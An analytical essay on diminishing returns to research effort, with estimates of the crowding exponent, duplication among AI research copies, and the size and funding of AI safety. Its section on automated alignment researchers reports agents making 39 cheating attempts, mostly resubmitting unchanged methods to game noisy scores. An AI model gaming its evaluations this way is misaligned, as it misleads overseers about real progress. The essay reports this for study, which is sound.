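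Cunningham and colleagues try to measure research effort more completely by combining staff, computing power for experiments, and computing power for AI systems that help with research, each weighted by its share of spending. This weighting assumes that companies buy inputs in the cheapest combination, so that an input's share of spending shows how much a small percentage increase in it would raise total research effort. No public figures show how much companies spend on running AI systems for research.

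They assume that efficiency and total effort each grow about threefold a year, which makes r equal to ln(3)/ln(3), or 1. Their other sources would give quite different values. With effort still growing threefold a year, r would be about 0.8 if efficiency grew 2.5-fold and about 2.1 if it grew tenfold.

The choice matters for their main conclusion. They measure AI capabilities with an index compiled by Epoch AI and calculate that progress would accelerate by itself if each additional point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate is 9%. But with an r of 2.1, the threshold would fall to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of the researchers call the calibration "very loose" and describe it as a first draft.

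A better estimate of r would still not distinguish crowding from depletion. A company could learn more by giving randomly chosen teams extra staff or computing power. Because this would be expensive, Cunningham and colleagues also suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Their answers about doubling researchers alone would give a rough estimate of λ.

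### How low could λ be?

The value of λ hasn't mattered much in the past because research effort has grown slowly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the growth of global research effort at under 5% a year. Ten years of 5% growth would multiply effort by 1.6, which would speed up discovery by 22% if λ were 0.4 or 44% if λ were 0.75. But the paper also estimates that the total cognitive work AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as human cognitive work. If AI work could replace human research, effort might increase a thousandfold, and the speed of discovery would depend greatly on λ.

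| λ | Speed-up from 10 times as many researchers | Speed-up from 1,000 times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 16 |
| 0.55 | 3.5 | 45 |
| 0.75 | 5.6 | 178 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 |

In an online discussion of AI forecasts, one participant proposed a median estimate of 0.4 for AI research but admitted there was little evidence for it. The same person thought Besiroglu saw some evidence for values as low as 0.2.

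Another participant found this implausible. If λ were 0.4 at every scale, a company with 1,000 researchers of average skill would achieve only as much as one average researcher working 16 times as fast. If λ were 0.2, the speedup needed would be only four times. The participant thought it barely conceivable that OpenAI's best researcher, working at 16 times normal speed, could compete with the whole company. But that comparison includes a difference in skill, and λ is supposed to measure only the effect of the number of researchers.

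The critic was much more willing to accept a λ of 0.4 for changes in the size of an already large team. At that value, 1,000 researchers achieve about as much as 100 working 2.5 times as fast, which seems reasonable. The critic's own median for such changes was about 0.55. These views are compatible if λ falls as teams grow. Going from one researcher to ten lets people specialise and check each other's work, and going from 100 to 1,000 may add less. It would then be a mistake to apply a value that suits large teams all the way down to a single person.

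The critic also suspected that the two were discussing different quantities. One was asking how much people lose by working in parallel instead of in sequence, while the other may have included the effect of sharing limited computing power.

This second effect could be large. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing AI models. Under their spending rule, doubling the number of researchers without adding computing power would raise research effort by a factor of 2^(1/3), or about 26%. Measured by staff numbers alone, λ would be only 0.33, even if no researchers duplicated each other's work. A low λ for AI research may therefore reflect a shortage of computing power.

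### Copies of the same researcher

Ekerdt and Wu found that returns to human research fall partly because new recruits are less able. AI systems doing research would avoid this problem, because a company can run a million equally able copies of its best system. Average ability would fall only if the company had to use weaker systems to save money.

Each extra copy of an AI system may add less than the last, even if all the copies are equally able, because copies with the same knowledge and habits may choose the same ideas and fail on the same problems. A human recruit who is slightly less able but thinks differently could add more than another copy.

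The first evidence that AI reduces variety came from work outside research. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026) describe a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which AI made individuals' work more creative but made the group's work less varied. Castellacci and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop in which AI systems learn from existing papers, help to write similar ones, and then learn from those.

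Song and colleagues (2025) tested leading models from four companies on chemistry and physics, and found that the errors of different models had correlations above 0.8. They attributed this to the models' similar training text rather than to similar designs.

Suppose two models each fail on half of a set of problems. If their failures are independent, both fail on 25%, so at least one succeeds on 75%. If the correlation between their failures is 0.8, both fail on 45%, so at least one succeeds on only 55%. Adding the second model raises the success rate by 5 percentage points instead of 25. Two copies of the same model could be even more alike than models from different companies.

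This evidence is about mistakes, not about which research ideas the models would pursue. It also does not show that AI systems overlap more than people do, since physicists read the same textbooks and often share the same misconceptions. A fair test would give AI systems and physicists the same problems and compare how often the members of each group made the same choices.

Systems that run many copies together can produce many different starting points. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, describe Anthropic's work on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the points at which a certain function equals zero. The AI system coordinated about sixty other agents and generated more than 600 initial ideas, though that number doesn't show how many were substantially different. It did not prove the hypothesis, but it proved that more than 66% of the points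 lie where the hypothesis places them, compared with a previous best of about 42%. A separate proof later reached the same bounds by another method, which duplicated the result but also helped confirm it.

Two groups using AI also announced closely related results about the equations of fluid flow in September 2026. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked for about a year with AI agents made by Anthropic and OpenAI. They posted results on two systems of equations. The next day, OpenAI announced a result on a third system. About 10,000 of its agents had produced that result in 88 hours. Buckmaster says OpenAI started its run after hearing of the pair's progress. OpenAI denies that his use of its agents influenced its work.

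If Buckmaster is right, this was a race for priority in which one side could assign thousands of agents almost at once. If the two efforts were independent, they nearly duplicated each other. Either way, people chose which problem to attack, so the case is little evidence of whether AI systems would make the same choices on their own. The results also differ, and mathematicians had not finished checking OpenAI's proof when Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote their paper.

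### More papers on fewer topics

Human scientists who use AI seem to publish more but cover a narrower range of topics. Castellacci and colleagues report on a 2026 study by Hao and colleagues, which examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Researchers whose work involved AI published 3.02 times as many papers as others and received 4.84 times as many citations. But AI adoption reduced the range of topics scientists studied by 4.63% and engagement between scientists by 22%.

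The gap in output does not show that AI tripled anyone's productivity, because scientists who adopt AI may already be more productive or may work in areas where people publish more. Kusumegi and colleagues analyzed 2.1 million preprints and found smaller increases in output from language models, between 23.7% and 89.3% depending on the field and the author's background.

The narrowing is small compared with the increase in papers. If every scientist published three times as much on a range of topics 4.63% smaller, there would be about 3.1 times as many papers for a given range of topics, compared with 3 times if the range hadn't shrunk. Whether this led to more duplication would depend on how many open questions each topic had.

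Hao and colleagues found that work using AI moved towards areas with the most data. This may be sensible for each scientist, since AI tools work better there. But questions with little data could then receive less attention even if they matter more, just as competition for credit can draw too many people to the most rewarding problems. The extra citations may strengthen the move towards data-rich areas, because a scientist who switches to a neglected question could lose them.

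### Could someone assign the work?

A company that runs thousands of AI researchers could avoid the duplication in the random-choice model by telling each one what to work on. This would be easier than directing human scientists, because copies of an AI don't compete for jobs or insist on choosing their own subjects.

A company that assigns problems to its own AI copies can still duplicate another company's work. Suppose two companies each run 1,000 copies in a field with 2,000 open problems of equal value. If both assign their copies to the same 1,000 problems, only those 1,000 are solved. If all 2,000 copies had chosen at random, they would have solved about 1,264. Companies that rank problems in the same way and keep their plans secret could therefore waste more effort than copies choosing at random.

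Sharing failed attempts could save even more work than assigning problems. The Decoder reports on METR's study of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Over 82 steps, contestants made training 33 times as fast. METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work, which implies a total of roughly 5,600 hours. In interviews, contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that did not work.

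METR then gave six AI models the same task separately, starting from a version that people had already improved many times. This is reasonable for comparing models, but it would be a poor way to run a research team because each model could use its budget on ideas that another had already ruled out. A shared record of failed ideas would prevent this, even if nobody assigned the work.

However, assigning work can't make up for what every copy lacks. A manager can require several copies working on a hard problem to try different methods, but only methods that someone has thought of. The manager may also favour one kind of research. In a simulation by Lu and colleagues, giving prolific authors more of the reviewing made the accepted papers cluster around those authors' interests. The result depends on the assumption that reviewers care much more about their own taste than about a paper's quality,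 but a single manager with strong preferences could have a similar effect.

Managers also need to know which results are correct before they tell other agents to build on them. Gusev and Bernal Neira ran groups of AI agents on topics in optimisation and the physical sciences, and had a fresh agent review every result. Within weeks, the agents had produced more than the two researchers could check themselves, and the researchers estimate that a full review would take months. In a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, 46% of those who saved time by using AI spent more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output.

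If people can check only 20 results a week, raising the agents' weekly output from 100 to 200 doesn't increase the number of checked results, even if every agent works on a different problem. Computers can check formal mathematical proofs, so this limit may matter less in mathematics than in fields where someone has to repeat an experiment.

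## Do these effects hold in AI safety research?

AI safety researchers try to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. Many work on alignment, which means getting a system to do what people intend. Nobody appears to have measured the marginal return in this field directly. People who argue about it rely on counts of researchers and funding, comparisons with other sciences, and impressions of newcomers. Since August 2026, they have also been able to draw on an experiment in which AI systems made over a hundred attempts at the same research problem.

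### How many people, and how much money

AI safety had about 620 full-time technical researchers at 68 organisations, and about 490 people in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work at 45 organisations, according to a count from September 2025. The compiler searched for organisations, partly with an AI research tool, and estimated the number of staff at each from its website. An exponential curve fitted to the number of technical researchers since 2010 grows by 21% a year.

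The total could easily be wrong by a large factor. The list leaves out people who do safety research at places not known for it, including many academics, and a reader noticed that it omits many Chinese groups. It lists ten researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where a member of staff counted about 18. It also includes Apart Research twice, with 10 and 40 people, which inflates the total. The curve holds each organisation's staff count constant from its founding, which makes the early field look too large and its growth too slow.

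Funding has grown much faster. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026 (*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026). Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders, whose figures total about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. These totals count some money twice because funders give through one another, and two of the 13 have no figure for 2025.

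The amount of research has probably not tripled along with the funding. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from Coefficient Giving, argues that most of the available capital is held up because very few advisers can find and check projects. According to the post, a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. Coefficient Giving has reason to stress the shortage when recruiting, but having too few advisers could plausibly lower output per dollar, as having too few microscopes would in a laboratory.

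The 2025 list also roughly shows what people work on. About 120 of the technical researchers work on interpretability, which means trying to explain what happens inside neural networks. About 100 work on evaluations, which test what AI systems can do and how they behave. Only eight work on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems. But roughly 200 are in a miscellaneous category, so the list doesn't show how many people work on the same problem.

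Grants may be more concentrated than staff. Longterm Wiki (2026), a machine-compiled reference site, relays an analysis of Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants in 2024, in which 68% of $28 million went to evaluations and benchmarks. The $28 million is only a fraction of what Open Philanthropy says it committed that year across its wider programme, so the 68% share may not hold for the rest of the money.

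### If returns are logarithmic

In an online discussion of work on AI risk, one participant's best guess was that returns had always been logarithmic, except perhaps for a period of increasing returns for the first 100 people or $100 million. Another said several cost-effectiveness estimates had also assumed logarithmic returns, but only for roughly the first $3 billion spent on AI safety. By Manifund's figures, 2025 and 2026 alone would account for about $2.4 billion of that.

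If returns are logarithmic, the value of one more researcher-year is inversely proportional to T, the total number of researcher-years already put into the field. In a field that has always grown by 21% a year and now has 620 people, T is about 620/ln(1.21), or 3,250 researcher-years, and it quadruples in a little over seven years. A year of work in 2025 would therefore be worth a quarter as much as one in early 2018.

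The field would still make steady progress, but it would have to grow by 21% a year just to keep its yearly output constant.

If the number of researchers tripled overnight, the next year's progress under the logarithmic rule would be about 2.6 times what it would have been otherwise, because the rule makes returns fall as past work accumulates, not as more people work at once. With a crowding exponent (λ) of 0.5 and no depletion, progress would be only 1.7 times as great. Funders trying to triple the field quickly therefore need to know λ, which they can't get from guesses about logarithmic returns.

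The logarithmic rule is based on a model of research as many separate problems. Some safety work fits that model, such as removing known faults from existing AI systems. If alignment is instead one problem of unknown difficulty, the rule can describe only expected returns, and the field's record so far can't confirm the rule.

### While the field was small

The first hundred people plausibly had increasing returns, for the reasons that apply to any small field. According to the fitted curve, AI safety passed 100 technical researchers around 2015 or 2016, but the true date was probably later because the curve overestimates the early numbers. Either way, the argument no longer applies to the field as a whole.

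Diminishing returns might still apply to parts of AI safety research. Agent foundations has eight researchers and interpretability has 120, so another researcher would probably add more to agent foundations if the work in both areas is equally promising, though it may not be. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which once had more agent foundations researchers than any other organization on the list, ended its technical work in 2024 and now does advocacy, so the area is small partly because experienced people have left it.

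### A field without agreed methods

Another participant in the discussion doubted that returns had to diminish. To this person, AI safety seemed "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that researchers don't yet agree on what the main problems are or what would count as solving them. If so, there may be no easy problems for early researchers to use up.

This objection is partly right, because problems are only depleted if they stay solved. If researchers can't recognise a solution, they may reopen the same question every few years, and the stock of open problems won't shrink. Past work also won't help much with new research. Depletion lowers the knowledge exponent (φ) and help from past work raises it, so if both effects are weak, φ would be near zero.

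A field without agreed methods can still be crowded. Duplication may even be worse there, because people can't easily tell whether someone has already shown that an approach fails. If one discovery gave the field shared methods, many more people could contribute at once, and the marginal return might rise well above its present level. The logarithmic formula would then fail to describe future returns, even if it fit past ones.

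The same participant was also unsure whether efforts so far, apart from those that brought people into the field, had done more good than harm. If some results help companies build dangerous systems sooner, a researcher's contribution can be negative, in which case how fast it diminishes hardly matters.

### The same first idea

The alignment researcher johnswentworth (2022) argues in *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* that newcomers' attempts at alignment are correlated. He guesses that about 75% of those from machine learning first suggest some version of training an AI to help align AI. Those with a more theoretical background tend to reinvent methods for inferring what humans want from their behaviour, as he did himself. Funders sometimes compare alignment research to venture capital, reasoning that they should fund almost everyone who wants to try because a few people will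 produce most of the value and nobody can pick them in advance. This reasoning requires the attempts to be uncorrelated.

To see how much duplication could matter, suppose each research direction has a 5% chance of succeeding, and one person is enough to find out. If twenty newcomers each try a different direction, there is a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. If fifteen of them choose the same direction and the other five each choose their own, they try only six directions, and the chance falls to 26%.

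This is an unusual kind of crowding. People with similar training have similar first ideas, so they would duplicate each other's work even if they entered the field one at a time, as long as each failed to learn from the last. In structural biology, by contrast, duplication happens because several teams see the same promising protein.

Several readers disputed the premise. evhub replied that these suggestions are less like ideas than "entire research topics unto themselves". If so, fifteen people who all want to use AI to align AI might be working on fifteen different questions, and the calculation above would exaggerate the overlap. Quintin Pope argued that the alignment community dismisses useful ideas too quickly and often for the wrong reasons. If he is right, a newcomer who persists with a familiar idea may be correcting the community's mistake.

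johnswentworth proposes to train newcomers to look for flaws in their own plans, so that they move on sooner. His exercises included learning to imagine his objections and those of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent early writer on AI risk. Jan Kulveit, another reader, thought that alignment research had on average suffered from too many people doing exactly this, because it pushed them to think in a crude version of Yudkowsky's terms. The remedy for one kind of similarity could thus produce another. johnswentworth answered that he presented the exercise as a model of one person's views, to be kept apart from the participants' own, and that participants did go on to disagree with him.

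He also estimates, from what he calls very limited data, that most newcomers take about five years to reach work that is plausibly useful. That delay alone could make returns appear to diminish. In a field that grows by 21% a year, at most 39% of the members have been there for five years, compared with at most 13% in a field that grows by 50% a year. If growth sped up from the lower rate to the higher, useful output per head would drop by two-thirds over the following years, even though experienced members would be as productive as before. The drop would reverse once growth slowed and the newcomers had matured.

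### Price's law and Lotka's law

Some people have tried to derive a law of returns from the study of publications. According to Price's law, half of a field's contributions come from the square root of the number of contributors. In a field of 620 people, about 25 would make half of the contributions. Someone has argued online that as the number of AI safety researchers grows exponentially, the field's total productivity will grow only linearly.

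The conclusion doesn't follow. If the top contributors each produce a fixed amount, however large the field becomes, total output is proportional to √N, where N is the number of researchers. The square root of an exponential is still an exponential, so with 21% more researchers each year, output would grow by 10% a year, not by a constant amount. Price's law also gives no reason to think that each top contributor's output stays fixed, because it concerns shares of output, which would be the same if everyone became twice as productive.

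Price's law also poorly describes how papers are divided among authors. In 50 datasets that Nicholls collected in 1988, the √N most prolific of N authors wrote considerably less than half of the papers. Other studies suggest that about 15% of authors write half of the papers, which would be 93 people out of 620.

Lotka's law, in which the number of authors with x publications is proportional to 1/x^α, fits better. Nicholls found an α of about 2.5 for the sciences and humanities. At that value, three-quarters of authors have published only one paper, and authors average about 1.9 papers each, however many authors there are. If a growing field kept the same α, twice as many researchers would write twice as many papers, and returns would be constant.

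One law seems to imply square-root returns and the other constant returns, but both implications depend on an added assumption about what stays fixed as the field grows. The laws describe only how unequal researchers are at a given time. The marginal return depends on what the field would have produced without its latest members, which neither law shows.

### Sparse autoencoders

The best-known case of many safety researchers working on the same method is the sparse autoencoder, which is used in interpretability. It is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. Researchers hoped each feature would correspond to a concept people could understand.

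In September 2023, a group that included Hoagy Cunningham and Lee Sharkey published results from using sparse autoencoders on language models. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic published a study that reached similar conclusions on a different model. In 2024, teams at Google DeepMind and OpenAI each proposed improved versions of the method. In March 2025, a Google DeepMind team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, a much simpler technique, at recognising harmful requests unlike those in the training data. The team gave the method lower priority and speculated that the field was putting too much effort into it.

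The two 2023 papers reported nearly the same discovery, but the second was still useful because it helped confirm the first when few people were sure that the method worked. The later variants were deliberate modifications of published work, as were the imputation tools in single-cell biology.

It is harder to say whether too many people worked on sparse autoencoders. Over-investment means that the last researchers to join would have achieved more elsewhere, as the model of researchers rushing to the best problems predicts. The method's disappointing results don't establish this, because linear probes would still have outperformed it if five people had worked on it instead of dozens. It matters more whether those five would have discovered this almost as soon. Comparing a new method with a simple one doesn't take a large community, which gives the team's speculation some support, but this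 is still one group's judgement of its own former project.

### Sixteen hundred methods from AI researchers

In 2022, johnswentworth called training an AI to help design aligned AI a bad idea. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested a limited version of it at Anthropic. They assigned five agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, to each of ten known failures of language models, such as deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

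An agent proposed a training method, applied it to a small language model for about half an hour on one processor, and received a score. The score combined three to five public benchmarks and measured how much the method had closed the gap between the original model and a perfect one. The agents could read one another's results in a shared forum. They worked for up to 48 hours and proposed 1,601 methods in total.

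Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers contributed 30 ideas on seven of the ten failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unequal. The humans could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

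More attempts kept finding better methods, but more and more slowly. On average, the first quarter of a run reached about 80% of the final score. Chance alone would produce nearly the same curve even if later attempts were as good as earlier ones, so the slowdown doesn't show that the search used up its best ideas early. If 150 attempts were independent draws from a distribution in which high scores are exponentially rare, the best of the first quarter would on average reach 75% of the final best.

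Chen and colleagues also ran two longer searches, each with twelve agents working for a week on ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. In these searches, the score rises with both the number of behaviours that improve and the size of the improvement.

| Time elapsed | Best accepted score, 32-billion-parameter model | Best accepted score, 72-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 11.2 | 4.2 |
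| 1 day | 17.1 | 20.2 |
| 3 days | 18.3 | 38.7 |
| 7 days | 21.6 | 38.7 |

On the larger model, the agents' best method was the 115th of the 227 they submitted. Again, this would not be surprising if all the attempts were equally good on average, because the best would then have a 51% chance of being among the first 115. But the agents were supposed to learn from earlier results, so their later attempts should have been better. Learning seems to have gained them little in the second half of that run.

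### How alike the methods were

For each failure, the agents converged on one approach. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. The agents mostly followed whichever approach dominated the published literature.

Chen and colleagues tried to counteract this on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. In some runs, they started each of the five agents from a different human idea. They measured variety as entropy over eight families of method, which would be 3 bits if the agents used all eight equally. The mixed teams started at 1.9 bits, equivalent to using nearly four families equally, while teams that shared one human idea started at 1.5. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second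 half of the run, every kind of team was near 0.4 bits, equivalent to 1.3 families, and the mixed teams had done no better than the others.

Convergence is not necessarily wasteful, because if one approach works best, the agents should refine it. On two of the ten failures, they switched approaches when a different one scored higher. Across the ten failures, teams that explored more widely did not score higher.

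Two other results suggest that similarity can limit progress. In one experiment on sycophancy, the agents could build whatever training data they liked but had to use ordinary supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. They proposed more methods than in any comparable run but closed only 4.5% of the gap, compared with 26.4% when they could use any approach. Allowing one more technique raised the figure to 18.7%. More attempts could not make up for the missing technique, just as more teams can't fix a mistaken theory that they all share.

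In the other experiment, an AI judge rejected any proposal it rated too predictable. The resulting methods matched or beat the ordinary ones on the benchmarks. In Petri, a separate test that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the unusual method for power seeking was much safer than the ordinary one, but the unusual method for sycophancy was worse. In one of the two cases, then, the agents had missed a better method by staying close to the literature.

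Some of the agents' work was plain duplication. Chen and colleagues caught 39 attempts at cheating, and in 26 of them an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score through random variation. These resubmissions could improve an agent's leaderboard score but added no knowledge.

We don't know how much the shared forum reduced repetition. The agents closed 23.3% of the gap on sycophancy with the forum and 17.1% without it, but each figure comes from one run, and repeated runs under the same conditions differed by more than 6.2 percentage points.

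### Doubtful measures of progress

These results depend on having a score. Chen and colleagues chose failures that already had benchmarks. The paper's title limits its claim to such failures, but the title of the blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, does not. Even with a benchmark, the score could be misleading. When a team worked on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document take control of a model, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. The same method closed only 2% of the gap on one related benchmark and widened it by 12% on another.

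In the week-long search on the smaller model, the highest raw score was 48.0, more than twice the best accepted score. The researchers rejected the method behind it because it made the model refuse harmless requests. Anyone looking only at the safety score would have concluded that returns were diminishing much less than they were.

The results on Petri were different again. On deception, mid-ranked methods were as safe as the winner. On prompt injection, they improved safety by 6.2 points, compared with 6.6 for the winner. Chen and colleagues can't tell whether returns had flattened, whether the small models could not become much safer, or whether returns were logarithmic and only looked flat on a linear scale. They tested only four methods for each of the two failures.

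Much alignment research has no score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that it includes important tasks on which people and AI systems can make the same mistakes without noticing. A programme could then produce increasingly convincing results without making the systems it studied any safer. Independent repetition is therefore more valuable in such a field than in one with reliable tests, provided that those who repeat the work don't share the original mistake.

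*AI Safety Isn't So Unique* replies that other fields have most of these difficulties. People can judge whether a safety paper is technically correct, and whether others build on it, about as well as they can elsewhere. Only the last step, judging whether the work will make a future superhuman system safe, is much harder. This is a fair correction, but marginal returns depend on that step. A count of papers or follow-up studies could show rising output in a subfield whose basic assumptions are wrong.

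Unpublished work inside AI companies makes both output and duplication harder to measure. For example, Chen and colleagues had one Claude model improve an early version of another, which came close to the released version's alignment score with about 2,400 training examples. Because Anthropic's training process is not public, outsiders can't tell whether the winning solution was new or repeated something the company had already done.

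### Working to a deadline

Researchers in most sciences can spread their work over as many years as it takes, but safety researchers want their results before companies build the systems those results are meant for. Nobody knows when companies will build them.

Crowding reduces output more under a deadline, because funders can't ease it by spreading the work over more years. If λ is 0.5 and past work has no effect, squeezing the same number of researcher-years into two years instead of ten would cut output by more than half.

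A deadline also affects counterfactual returns. Getting a result a year sooner may matter enormously if the deadline falls within that year, but very little otherwise. The field then loses little when a researcher comes second to a result, but a result that arrives too late may be worthless even if it is original.

The five years that johnswentworth thinks most newcomers need before they do useful work may therefore matter more than any exponent. Someone who entered the field in 2026 would start useful work in 2031. His training programme, johnswentworth believes, shortened the wait by about three years for the typical participant, which would move the start to 2028. If the deadline fell in 2030, a newcomer without the programme would contribute nothing in time and a typical participant would have two years, even if the field had no crowding and plenty of easy problems left.
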